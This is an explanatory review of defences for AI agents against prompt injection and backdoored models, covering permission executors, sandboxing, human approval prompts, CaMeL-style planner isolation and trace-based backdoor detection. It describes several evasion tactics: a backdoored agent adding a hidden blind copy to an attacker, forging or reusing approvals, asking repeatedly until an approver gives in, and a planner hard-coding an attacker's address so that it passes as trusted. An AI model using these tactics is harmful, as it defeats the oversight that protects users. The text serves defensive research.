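The main drawback was a drop of about nine percentage points in the share of ordinary tasks completed. Checking the rules took around 15 milliseconds, far less than a model takes to respond. In a smaller test without the reference numbers, secrets leaked between agents in 5 of 24 attacked runs, compared with none with the full system.

The benchmark attacks were prompt injections, but Ma and Schmid also tested the executor against agent software that an attacker fully controlled, which is closer to the situation with a backdoored model. The software forged approvals, reused old ones and altered requests. The executor rejected all 25 attempts and accepted all four legitimate requests, though 25 cases can't cover everything an attacker might try.

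Isolation limits what a malicious command can reach. *SoK* recommends a fresh workspace for each session, a restricted user account, read-only access to files and no network access by default. Deleting the workspace after each session also removes anything a backdoor left there for the next one, but it doesn't clear long-term memory that the agent keeps elsewhere.

### Asking someone to confirm

The software can wait for a person's approval before taking an action that is hard to undo, such as a payment. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends that the approval prompt describe the actual effect, including the recipients and the attachment, instead of just displaying "continue?" The model shouldn't write this description, because a compromised model can leave out the harmful part.

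*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested this with 15 language models acting as automatic approvers. In one case, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent adds a blind copy to an attacker. When the agent's description of the email omitted the copy, all 15 models approved the email. When trusted software generated the description from the tool call, all 15 refused.

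With the trusted description, approvers caught 98% of all the attacks in this test, up from 30% without it. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. After approval, the software must run the same call that the person approved. Kodathala and colleagues could check this in eight agent programs, and in four of them the call could change after approval.

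They didn't test people, who may do much worse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately still allowed about 40% of those seven.

Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. This cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but around 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead. People mostly chose "ask" and then said yes. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them. The unrequested actions were whole extra actions, which should be easier to notice than a changed account number in a payment the user did request.

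Frequent prompts also wear people down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't explained what the command would do. A compromised agent can exploit this by asking repeatedly, which worked 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver, even with the trusted descriptions. Developers would do better to save requests for a few consequential actions.

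### When the planning model is compromised

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, enforces permissions outside the model, but its main purpose is to stop prompt injection. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a short program. It never reads emails, web pages or other outside data.
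2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, extracts information from the outside data.
3. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its source and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, rules written in ordinary code check the call and its labels, then allow or refuse it.

A malicious email can't change the plan because the planner never reads the email. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo. But CaMeL needs extra model calls and, according to Tallam and Miller, completes 67% of the benchmark's tasks.

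A backdoor in the planner is a separate problem. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, excludes this case by assuming that the attacker can't access or modify the planning model. *ToolFence* (2026), another permission system, makes the same assumption about its base model.

If a user asks an agent to message Bob about a meeting, a planner without a backdoor writes a step that finds Bob's address in a conversation, and the interpreter labels the result as outside data. A backdoored planner could write the attacker's address directly into the program. CaMeLoT, an extension that checks the whole plan before it runs, labels such constants "trusted". One of its example rules allows messages only to trusted recipients, so it would allow a message to the attacker's address and block one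 to Bob's real address.

The interpreter can still enforce other rules when the planner is compromised, but only those that don't depend on trusting the planner. For example, if company files may go only to company addresses, the interpreter can refuse the attacker's address no matter which model wrote it. Nikolaou and colleagues say that CaMeL's rules can block some unsafe actions even when the plan is corrupt.

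ScopeGate, SecureClaw and *AgentCap* (2026) don't rely on it. *AgentCap* limits a compromised agent to the actions in a permission that the agent can't forge. How well such a guarantee limits harm depends on someone correctly deciding which actions each task needs.

A developer could also use a downloaded model only in the quarantined role, with a planner from a source they trust. A backdoor in the downloaded model then couldn't call any tools, but it could return false information. Foerster and colleagues show that if the model that reads the screen reports an advert as a cookie notice, an agent following the plan may click on it and open a malicious site. Their design also reduces performance to at most 57% of what leading models achieve on a benchmark of computer tasks.

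### Detecting a backdoor from an agent's behaviour

An execution trace records what an agent did, including its tool calls, their timing and the amount of data they handled. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, November 2025) tested whether a program could recognise backdoored agents from 1,198 traces of six models. Half of the traces were normal, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

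| Detector trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model | The same model | 92.7% |
| One model | The other five | 49.2% |
| All six models | All six | 89.8% |
| All six models, plus the name of the model | All six | 90.6% |

A detector trained on one model was useless on the others. Sanna attributes this mainly to timing, which varied widely between models, though some of the variation may come from the different companies' servers. Training the detector on every model improved it, and adding the model's name helped only slightly more. Sanna recommends 200 traces per model, half of them backdoored, but someone who has just downloaded an unfamiliar model has no backdoored traces to train on.

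Even a detector with the right training data would raise many false alarms. In Sanna's example, a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and 100 of them are backdoored. The detector catches 93 of the backdoored sessions but also flags about 703 normal ones, so about one alert in nine is real.

The study excludes altered weights, and none of the six models had a backdoor in its file. Sanna simulated the attacks by putting malicious examples in the prompt, which resembles a template backdoor, or by replacing tools with ones that leaked data. The attacks were also easy to notice. Agents given the malicious examples read 12.3 files on average, compared with 2.1 normally, and Sanna checked that every backdoored trace differed measurably from normal ones. A fetch call with an altered address uses the same tool at the same point in the task as a normal call, with a slightly longer argument. The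 detector might well miss it, but a simple check of the destination would catch it.
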